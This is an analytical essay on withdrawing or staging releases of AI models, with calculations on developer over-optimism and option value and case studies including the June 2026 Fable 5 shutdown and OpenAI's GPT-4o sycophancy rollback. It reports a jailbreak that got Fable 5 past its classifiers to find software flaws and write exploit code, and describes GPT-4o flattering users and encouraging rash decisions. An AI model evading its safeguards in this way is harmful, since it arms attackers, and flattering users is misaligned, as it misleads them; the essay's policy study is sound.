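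The most direct evidence, however, suggests that people usually act too often. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers and judges. Everyone in a group had the same goal but different information, and any one of them could make a risky event happen. Participants often went ahead when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, which is close to the naive rule. Reluctance to be solely responsible for a bad outcome held some of them back, but the tendency to go ahead was usually stronger. The reluctance did reduce excess risk-taking when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

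An off switch lowers the stakes, or seems to, so it may weaken the one restraint that these experiments found. Lewis and colleagues did not test this. A natural next experiment would let some participants reverse their decision at a price.

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when something makes an activity safer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by Hedlund, who found the effect in some settings and not in others, depending on how visible the safety measure was, how effective people thought it was, whether they had a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they had. An AI company with an off switch seems to meet all these conditions, because it knows about the switch, controls it, probably trusts it, and can earn money by launching sooner. However, nearly all the research concerns personal injury and health,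 where the person taking the extra risk also bears much of the harm.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model of competing AI companies. When a breakthrough makes AI systems safer at any given level of performance, the companies respond by building riskier, higher-performing systems to beat their rivals. This extra risk-taking can cancel the whole safety gain. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that total risk would rise, because that result requires restrictive assumptions.

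This can be reconciled with the table, where even a lone developer's expected harm rises from 0.016 to 0.116 once it has an off switch. Its expected benefits rise by more, from 0.022 to 0.212, so the extra risk is worth taking. With five naive developers, expected harm rises from 0.078 to 0.461, just below the expected benefits of 0.468. Modeling Cooperation also uses a different measure of success, the risk of disaster, while the table uses benefits minus harm.

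In Modeling Cooperation's model, a safety improvement always reduces risk if companies already push performance as far as they practically can, because they have no room to take more risk. For the same reason, an off switch in the other model cannot add many launches if companies would launch almost everything anyway. AI companies may already take some steps in almost every case, and for those steps an off switch is simply an improvement.

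### When the most optimistic developer decides whether to withdraw

The expected-loss formula uses a fixed withdrawal rate, but in practice the rate usually depends on the over-optimistic developer that took the step.

Suppose that, in the original model, five developers consider a step whose true value is V* = −1, and at least one goes ahead. On average, the most optimistic developer estimates the value at about +0.6, which is 1.6 too high, and the other four estimate it at about −1.1. Most of the others would have withdrawn the step on the first day.

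Suppose the launch produces one new piece of evidence, as accurate as the developer's original estimate, and the developer weighs the two equally. It will still think the step was good in 36% of cases. A reviewer who took no part in the original decision and looked only at the new evidence would make that mistake in 16% of cases. After four new pieces of evidence, the figures fall to 5% and 2%. So even a fair-minded developer tends to withdraw late, though it does change its mind as evidence accumulates.

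Developers may be biased when they judge their own decisions. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a course of action that is going badly. In Barry Staw's classic 1976 experiment, students made investment decisions for an imaginary company, and those responsible for a first choice that had failed put especially large sums into it.

In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) repeated this with 400 people online. Some participants chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million, and others learned that a different manager had chosen. After seeing five years of results, everyone divided another $20 million between the divisions. When the results were bad, people who had made the first choice gave the failing division an average of $8.41 million, compared with $6.99 million from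 people who had inherited the choice.

The replication only partly supported Staw. People who had made the first choice also gave more when the results were good ($11.49 million against $9.02 million), and there was no sign that failure strengthened the effect of responsibility. Bad results made everyone give less, whereas in Staw's experiment they had made people give more. This suggests that people who are responsible for a decision do cut back after bad news, but from a higher starting amount. Dhanda and colleagues also tried to replicate another responsibility experiment, involving a bet on when a bus would arrive, and found no effect.

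It is unclear how far any of this applies to a company with a dangerous product. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that most experiments on escalation use hypothetical scenarios and that almost none test the effect of responsibility when the consequences are real. A real company also has other reasons to delay. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* lists some of them, including overconfidence, organisational obstacles and the reputational damage of admitting failure. It also mentions publicly stated limits or stopping points as a pressure against delay. A developer could use that pressure by announcing before launch which findings would make it withdraw the model.

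The effect of late withdrawal depends on the kind of harm. If optimism lengthens the average delay from a month to a year, the expected loss from slow harm with k = 0.2 rises modestly, from 0.148 to 0.187. But the chance of withdrawing too late to prevent a catastrophe that would take ten years to arrive on average rises from 0.8% to 9%.

An obvious remedy is to let someone else withdraw the step, but this can create the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also applies when any member of a group can block an initiative, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. Suppose any one of five independent bodies could force a developer to withdraw a model, and each judged as accurately as the developers in the original example. At least one would force the withdrawal of a good model (V* = +1) in 58% of cases. Requiring two of the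 five to agree would reduce this to 18%, and would still force the withdrawal of a bad model (V* = −1) more than 99% of the time. These figures again assume independent errors.

### When another developer repeats the step

A permanent step can effectively happen only once, because after one company has published a dangerous set of weights, a second company that publishes the same weights adds little. A retractable step can happen again after each withdrawal, and each time it can cause some harm that can't be undone.

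Suppose that every developer that misjudges the step takes it once, in turn, and learns nothing from the others' withdrawals. With five developers and V* = −1, the average number of launches is 0.79, and the chance of at least one is 58%. With k = 0.2 and a one-month delay, the expected loss rises from 0.148 to 0.204 with five developers, and from 0.211 to 0.407 with ten. The increase is larger with ten because the average number of launches keeps growing with the number of developers, while the chance of at least one launch cannot exceed 100%. With about 25 developers, a series of launches and withdrawals would do as much expected harm as a single permanent step.

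This calculation is pessimistic because rivals may learn from a withdrawal and because the harms may overlap. Attackers who already have a list of software flaws gain less from a second model that can produce the same list. But attackers who have seen one launch may be better prepared to exploit the next one quickly.

Whether a rival repeats the step also depends on the competition between them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants raced each other and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and were more likely to keep choosing it after both players had done so. A leading company that withdraws may fall behind too, and then be tempted to relaunch too soon.

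*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of technology races between states, finds that when the rivalry is only moderate or the lagging state is not very capable, that state avoids a risky technology until it catches up. If AI companies behave similarly, a close and hostile competitor is the most likely to repeat a withdrawn step. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* compares separate developers with a single planner who decides for all of them. The planner has no rival, so it has no reason to launch before the expected gain to everyone exceeds the expected loss from ruin.

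The most wasteful outcome is the tug-of-war between disagreeing actors that Bostrom and colleagues mention. With hosted AI models, a regulator might order a model offline and a court might allow it back, or a company might withdraw a feature and restore it when a competitor offers the same thing. If the chance of another launch after each withdrawal is q, there will be 1/(1 − q) launches on average, including the first. At q = 0.5, the expected loss doubles from 0.148 to 0.297. At about q = 0.74, it reaches 0.58, the expected loss from a permanent step, even though each launch lasts only a month on average.

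## Trying a step in order to learn, and waiting in order to learn

In most of the calculations so far, developers had a fixed amount of evidence when they decided. A developer can often get more, either by waiting or by taking the step and watching what happens. Waiting delays any benefits of the step, but a developer who takes a permanent step gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value".

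*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied the idea to wild land. A landowner who preserves the land can still develop it next year, but can't restore it after developing it. If next year will bring better information about what the wilderness is worth, a comparison that ignores this favours development too much, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) reached a similar result. Economists now call this extra reason to hold back from a permanent step the irreversibility effect.

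Companies face the same problem when they build factories. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) assumes that with most investments, a company can't get its money back but can put off spending it. A factory that looks slightly profitable today may therefore not be worth building yet. Dixit and Pindyck developed this into a general theory of investment in a 1994 book, using methods for pricing financial options.

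### A worked example

Suppose a step has a 70% chance of gaining 10 and a 30% chance of losing 20. Taking it now, with no way to reverse it, gains 7 − 6 = 1 on average, so a developer that considers only today's odds would go ahead.

Now suppose the developer could wait until it knows whether the step is good, but would lose a tenth of the gain by waiting. It would then take the step only if the step is good, for an expected value of 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. If it could instead act now and limit the loss to 4 by withdrawing when the step turns out badly, the expected value would be 7 − 1.2 = 5.8.

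Waiting is slightly better than acting now, but only because the developer will learn the truth without acting. If the developer can learn it only by acting, waiting loses a tenth of the gain and provides no information.

| | Truth arrives with time | Truth emerges only through use |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, permanently | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, then decide on a permanent step | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| Act now, withdraw if harmful | 5.8 | 5.8 |

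Economists measure the advantage of waiting in two ways. The OECD defines Arrow and Fisher's version, quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying. In the example it is 6, the difference between waiting with and without learning. Dixit and Pindyck's version compares waiting with acting now, so it subtracts the 0.7 of expected gain lost by delaying and comes to 5.3. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the two relate.

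Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the ranking of waiting and the retractable trial. Even when waiting would reveal the truth, the trial is better if withdrawal limits the loss to less than about 2.3, or if waiting reduces the gain by more than about 17%.

The quality of the information also matters. Suppose waiting means testing the model in a laboratory, and the tests sometimes miss a harmful model but never flag a good one. Testing followed by a permanent step is better than the immediate trial only if the tests catch more than 92% of harmful models. If the step is retractable, the tests need to catch only 58%, because the developer can still withdraw the model if they miss something. So a developer that can withdraw its model can often justify some testing first, but doesn't need to wait until it is nearly sure.

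According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption at one time for consumption at another. The example avoids this complication by adding up gains and losses.

### Two models of AI adoption

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information comes with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning. Two economic models of AI differ on this assumption, which partly explains why they lead to different recommendations.

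Acemoglu and Lensman assume independent learning, meaning that wider use of AI in the economy doesn't make a disaster that reveals the technology's harms any more likely to come early. Each year without a disaster maksociety a little more confident that none is coming. In their numerical example, the chance that AI is harmful starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance that AI is harmful falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40.

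Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors using AI when the disaster strikes can't switch back, and that the damage in each sector is between one and five times what it produces. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to start with the least dangerous sectors and add the others gradually. Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI raises the growth rate from 2% to 2.6%, and nearly 60 years if AI raises it to 3.8%. Without regulation, companies adopt AI faster because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing AI use, with a higher tax in sectors that are less likely to be able to switch back, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

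Gans assumes instead that people discover harm by using AI. If a technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so a planner can't learn without some adoption. The table shows how a planner's best level of early adoption changes when the planner expects to learn rather than expecting to learn nothing. An optimist here is someone who thinks AI's benefits exceed its expected harm.

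| How harm comes to light | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less; some pessimists adopt more |
| Through time or laboratory work | No change | Optimists adopt less; pessimists don't change |

The surprising entry is the pessimist who adopts more of a technology that can't be withdrawn. With the same benefit of 1 and damage of 4 as before, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt fully if the chance of harm were below 25%, and otherwise not at all. A planner who learns through use should begin with about 69% adoption when the chance of harm is 20%, and with about 45% when it is 27%. Above roughly 29%, no trial is worthwhile. (These figures come from maximising Gans's welfare expression directly, because the draft's printed formulas for partial adoption contain slips.)

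Partial adoption helps because a small trial, even a permanent one, commits only a small part of the economy. A developer can't publish a model's weights to just 45% of the economy, since anyone can use a public download link. It has to take some other small step, such as offering hosted access or releasing a weaker model.

Acemoglu and Lensman give every sector some chance of getting stuck with AI, while Gans treats fully reversible and fully permanent adoption as separate cases. If that chance were zero, Acemoglu and Lensman's planner would adopt AI in each sector as soon as it outperformed the old technology, so their case for delay depends entirely on irreversibility. Gans's clearest advice to speed up applies only to reversible adoption. For permanent adoption, both models imply that an optimist should slow down.

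Gans attributes the disagreement mainly to the other assumption, about whether learning requires use. Neither version of that assumption fits every harm. A laboratory can test whether a model finds software flaws, and the answer probably won't change much after launch. But *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as hard to assess without real use. These harms depend on how people respond. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that society might learn something from early adoption, and they leave experiments with a few sectors to future research.

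### When several developers can learn from one trial

Both models have a single planner. When there are several developers, the others can all learn from one developer's retractable trial, which gives them a way to correct the unilateralist's curse without first reaching an agreement.

In the earlier example with five developers and V* = −1, a permanent step had an expected loss of 0.58. If the most optimistic developer first offers the model through hosted access, withdraws it after a month on average, and convinces the others that the step was a mistake, the expected loss falls to 0.148, the value calculated for k = 0.2. Most of the benefit comes from being able to retract the mistake, but the other developers also have to accept the result.

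Others can learn from a trial only if they can see its results. The company running it has the usage logs and may have commercial reasons not to publish them. Rivals may see only that the model is still online, and could mistake that for evidence of safety even if nobody has looked for harm. Shared incident reports, and reviewers less optimistic than the developer, would make a trial more informative to everyone else.

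Being able to learn from another developer's attempt also gives each developer a reason to wait. In the worked example, a developer that tries the step gets 5.8, while one that waits for someone else's result gets 6.3. If nobody tries, nobody gains anything. Suppose the developers each decide once, simultaneously and without consulting each other, and each tries with a probability at which trying and waiting are equally attractive. With five developers, there is only about a 4% chance that nobody tries, because going first is nearly as good as waiting for someone else's result.

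The chance that nobody tries becomes a major problem if the first developer also bears most of the blame. If lawsuits and bad publicity reduce the value of going first to 2, nobody tries 47% of the time with two developers and 62% of the time with five. A group can therefore take too many steps that look profitable to one member and run too few trials that would mainly benefit the others.

The first problem is probably the bigger one for AI companies, because launching first can win customers, a benefit the example leaves out. Free-riding seems more likely with trials that produce information but little revenue, such as a long period of gated access for a few hundred software maintainers. Governments could pay for those trials, or the companies could share the cost.

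### Staged release

Developers put learning by trial into practice through staged release, in which they make a model available in steps and decide after each one whether to continue. OpenAI made the approach well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. It worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only a version with about a twelfth as many weights. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

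OpenAI could not undo any stage of the GPT-2 release, but it could decline to publish the next version. Releasing in stages limited the size of each mistake, much like partial adoption in Gans's model. However, a small model's record is weak evidence about a larger, more capable one. Other people also limited what OpenAI could gain by waiting. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own version of the full-size model, three months before OpenAI published the original.

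*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by the AI company Thinking Machines, treats a weight release as irreversible and proposes earlier stages of access that the company can withdraw. These include a monitored API, hosted fine-tuning (in which customers retrain the model on the company's own servers) and access for vetted defenders. At each stage the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model it holds back today could still qualify for release once defences have improved.

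Thinking Machines had not used all of these stages for its first model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on July 15 that the full weights were available at launch, while a smaller version would stay in preview until testing finished. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) announced the release of the smaller model's weights on July 30.

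Thinking Machines did most of its learning about Inkling before release. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and retrained the models to see how dangerous they could become. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This is a reasonable test for a model behind the frontier, but it depends on comparable open models being available, so it gives little guidance to the first company to publish a new dangerous ability.

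The next model followed the sequence more closely. On November 5, Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced that the model was available through Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, but kept the weights closed. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. Because this permanent step was separate from the launch, bad test results could still prevent the weights from being published.

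A week is enough for some tests but leaves little time to learn from users. If a harm takes a week on average to appear, and is equally likely to appear at any time, it has a 63% chance of appearing within the first week. The chance is 21% if the average is a month, and 2% if it is a year. A developer that initially saw a 30% chance of a harm that takes a month on average to appear should still see a 25% chance after a week without it. Thinking Machines has a reason to move quickly, because what defenders learn from a model soon goes out of date as AI improves.

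### What a hosted trial can't teach about weights

Even a long hosted trial tests a different step from releasing the weights, because the developer sees mostly the version it chose to offer, not the altered versions that people make from downloaded weights. Hosted fine-tuning narrows this gap, since customers alter the model where the developer can watch. So does the worst-case retraining that Thinking Machines carried out, although its results depend on the skill and budget of the people doing it. Outsiders may find a better method a year later, when the weights are already public.

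A hosted trial can also miss slow harms. Students may lose skills over several years, and a criminal group may need months to turn a model's advice into an attack. A trial could run long enough to catch these harms, but commercial pressure and rival releases make that unlikely.

The trial also provides little evidence about people who never took part. Developers give gated access only to users they consider trustworthy. Public hosted access reaches more people, but someone planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid a service that keeps logs and wait for the weights. Their absence from the trial would then be a result of the monitoring, which ends when the weights are released.

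Suppose the developer in the worked example runs a hosted trial, withdraws the model if it sees harm, and otherwise publishes the weights. If the trial exposes every harmful model, the plan is worth 5.8, as before. If it exposes half of them, the plan is worth 3.4, because the rest go on to cause the full loss of 20. If it exposes none, the plan is worth 1, the same as publishing immediately. The trial is still worth running in the middle case, but a clean result reduces the chance of harm only from 30% to about 18%.

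A developer could keep the model hosted indefinitely. That preserves the ability to shut it down but gives up any benefits of releasing the weights, such as research by outsiders or use by people who can't send their data to another company.

### The permanent costs of delay

Withholding a useful model can also do permanent harm, as with the water plants. A medical model that reaches a hospital late can't help patients who have already died. The OECD notes that both the costs and the benefits of a policy can be irreversible. Thinking Machines adds a political harm: without strong open models, the expertise to train and deploy AI may become concentrated in a few companies. If that happened, a later release might not spread it out again.

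These losses should be counted, and the worked example already does so in a simple way, because the developer permanently loses a tenth of the gain by waiting. But the example assumes that one period of waiting is enough to reveal the truth. Suppose instead that the developer loses another tenth of the remaining gain each period and has only some chance of learning the truth. Waiting then beats the retractable trial only if that chance is above about 54% per period, but it beats an immediate permanent step if the chance is above about 2%. The loss from delay is therefore a strong reason to run a retractable trial instead of waiting, if one is possible, but a much weaker reason to go straight to a permanent release.

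The balance would change if waiting did more harm. Acemoglu and Lensman find that short delays matter little when the technology grows quickly, because most of its benefits lie in the future. Their model measures those benefits for a representative household that lives forever, so it probably understates the harm of delaying medical uses, where some patients die waiting. When an AI model's main new ability is attacking software, the people harmed by delay are mostly defenders, and gated access can give many of them the benefit without a public release.

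## Withdrawing a model that users reach through the developer's servers

A hosted trial protects people only if the developer can stop it. Shutting down the whole model is the most drastic option, but there are several milder ones. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that companies be able to quickly cut off some users or functions while leaving the rest running. The table lists the main options.

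| Measure | What it ends | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the model off | All use through the developer's servers | Answers people already have, and other models with similar abilities |
| Reverting to an earlier version | The new version's behaviour | Anything people did on its advice, and the earlier version's own faults |
| Adding a filter | Requests that the filter recognises | The underlying ability, for anyone who finds another way to reach it |
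| Removing users | Those users' access | What they learned, and any other account they can open or borrow |
| Limiting a feature | One function, or heavy use of it | Slower misuse, and misuse through other functions |

None of these measures takes back an answer that someone has already copied. The developer keeps the weights in every case, so it can also reverse the withdrawal. Reversing a shutdown still leaves some permanent losses, such as the work that users could not do while the model was off.

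### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The fullest record of a shutdown comes from June 2026. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for everyone and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block hacking requests. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that anyone who got slightly past them would still be unlikely to reach anything dangerous.

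Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

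The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placing both models under export controls, and they were offline by about 10 pm.

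The order applied only to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone. Its other models remained available. A developer that knows little about its users may have to either keep a model open to all of them or close it to all of them, even if the law requires only a narrower restriction.

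According to Freifeld's report for Reuters, Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work.

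Anthropic objected the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It also said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases.

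Anthropic's later tests supported its position. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but some outsiders agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

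Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a much more serious version of events, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the underlying model. Anthropic denies that the technique exposed any ability specific to Mythos. Fable 5's return fits Anthropic's account better, since the main technical change was one new classifier.

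The two models returned on different terms. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of June 26 that allowed Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Lutnick could change the list at any time. Fable 5 was still barred, even though it had more safeguards. It was a public product, so the government could not name everyone who would use it, as it could for Mythos 5.

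On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so some of the disruption from the withdrawal continued after the model came back. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed restoring access for others.

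### Who can force a withdrawal

Until June 2026, the US government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. An executive order signed ten days before the shutdown had set up a voluntary system for testing models before release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 under such an arrangement and approved its launch. If so, the government approved the model and then forced its withdrawal within days because an outside company had found something new.

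The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something and takes effect at once. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis at least plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model receives an answer, not the weights, and the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules. The government might reply that outsiders can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order on similar grounds, a week before the department withdrew it.

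Whatever its legal merits, the order worked because one company controlled access to the model. The same order would have little effect on a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the order and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). In the earlier calculation with five independent bodies, requiring two to agree made them much less likely to withdraw a good model. Officials from the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the White House took part in the discussions about Fable 5, but they were reacting to much the same report, so their errors probably overlapped. A second opinion from people who had tested the jailbreak themselves would have been more useful.

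A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access. That may be true, but the company's refusal alone gave officials little evidence about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Over-optimistic developers tend to withdraw models late, but a developer that was right about its model would also resist.

A shutdown can also be justified at first and then last too long. Suppose that each day without Fable 5 does its users 1 unit of harm, and each day with a serious jailbreak open does 20. Pausing the model is then worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is serious is above 5%. On the Friday evening, an official with little technical information could reasonably have put the chance higher than that. Once independent testers had confirmed that a much weaker model could do the same thing, the chance would have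 fallen well below 5%, and every further day offline would have done more harm than good. Fable 5 was off for more than 18 days. On these invented numbers, the length of the shutdown is easier to criticise than the decision to start it.

The people who lost access included many defenders. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the shutdown hurt them, angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground. Some of that harm lasts, because a hospital or bank that has seen a model disappear overnight may hesitate to depend on the next one.

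Anthropic has since proposed a way to decide faster. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. Agreeing on a scale in advance would not have settled every argument, but the company and the government would at least have been arguing about the same question that Friday afternoon.

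### A reversal that the developer chose

OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its ChatGPT app, without a government order. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account. The company began rolling out the update on April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

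OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours because moving so much traffic at once could have caused new faults.

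Several changes that had looked good individually seem to have caused the problem together. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People often like being agreed with, and OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's tests before launch had mostly come out well, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although it had researchers working on related problems. It had also given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. A staged trial like this should have exposed a bad update, but it measured approval, which flattery tends to increase. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company weighed their unease against the good results and launched.

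Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch even when the measurements looked good, and would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. These changes should help with sycophancy, but would help less with a fault that testers also miss.

Restoring the old version also did not help people who had already sent an angry message or made a rash decision on the model's advice. The company did not say how many such people there were, and it probably had no way to find out.

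### When users want the model back

Four months later OpenAI tried to remove GPT-4o altogether and found that much harder. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it took GPT-4o and several other older models out of ChatGPT as a product decision, not a safety measure. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI gave no notice and that the older models disappeared as soon as a user's account received GPT-5. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By August 12 all paying users had it again, and OpenAI had promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

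*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the protest, which gathered under the hashtag #Keep4o. In about 27% of them, people described an emotional attachment to the model, for example as a companion. Others had practical reasons. They had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around its particular answers, and some found GPT-5 less reliable for complex tasks. About 6% of posts expressed both kinds of dependence.

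*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examines a larger set of roughly 57,000 posts. The largest group, about 30%, concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI. Another theme was how the company managed the change, including how much notice it gave and whether the replacement was ready. These posts come mainly from people who cared enough to join the argument, so neither study can show what share of all users felt the same way.

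On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Given ChatGPT's size, that is still probably hundreds of thousands of people. The announcement set off another protest, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, found people trying to recreate the model themselves. This time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

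This time, users had had six more months to move and about two weeks' notice, and OpenAI had given its newer models a warmer style and more personality settings. The removal was also partial. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that the model would remain available to software developers through the API.

In the expected-loss formula, this resistance is part of c, the cost of withdrawing. Hardly anyone could have come to depend on the flattering update, which was less than a week old when OpenAI reversed it, but GPT-4o itself had been in ChatGPT for fifteen months before OpenAI withdrew it. A company can lower c by giving notice and preparing a substitute, but it can't give much notice when it withdraws a model because of danger, and the Fable 5 shutdown allowed for none. A developer that might need to withdraw a model urgently would do better to keep an acceptable older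 model running from the start, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8.

### Starting behind a gate

Limiting who gets a model also limits how many people come to depend on it. In *Project Glasswing* (April 7, 2026), Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model with hacking skills similar to those of Mythos 5, and said that it did not plan to release the model generally. It gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had comparable tools.

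By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Ending their access would not have undone any repairs, so the good effects of a gated release, like the bad ones, can outlast it. The lists of unrepaired flaws would also have remained, and Anthropic said that checking and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them.

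On June 2 Anthropic extended restricted access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, which limited how long the restriction could be useful. It also said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it launched Fable 5 with what it described as its strongest safeguards so far. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch, so the two statements are not strictly contradictory, but they may help explain why officials were quick to doubt Fable 5.

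Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes a small private group that gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for a contractor of Anthropic's, and the group used information that hackers had taken from another company to guess where the model was. The group had reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared. Because the group could use the model but did not have its weights, Anthropic could still cut off access once it found them.

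Removing a user that the developer already knows about is much easier. American officials suspected SK Telecom, a South Korean company with access to Mythos, of having ties to China, which SK Telecom denies. The White House asked Anthropic to cut it off, and The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* reports that Anthropic did so right away. No other customer lost anything, but SK Telecom kept whatever it had already learned. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that trust between Anthropic and US security officials was damaged because the list of organisations with access was growing and included a South Korean telecoms company.

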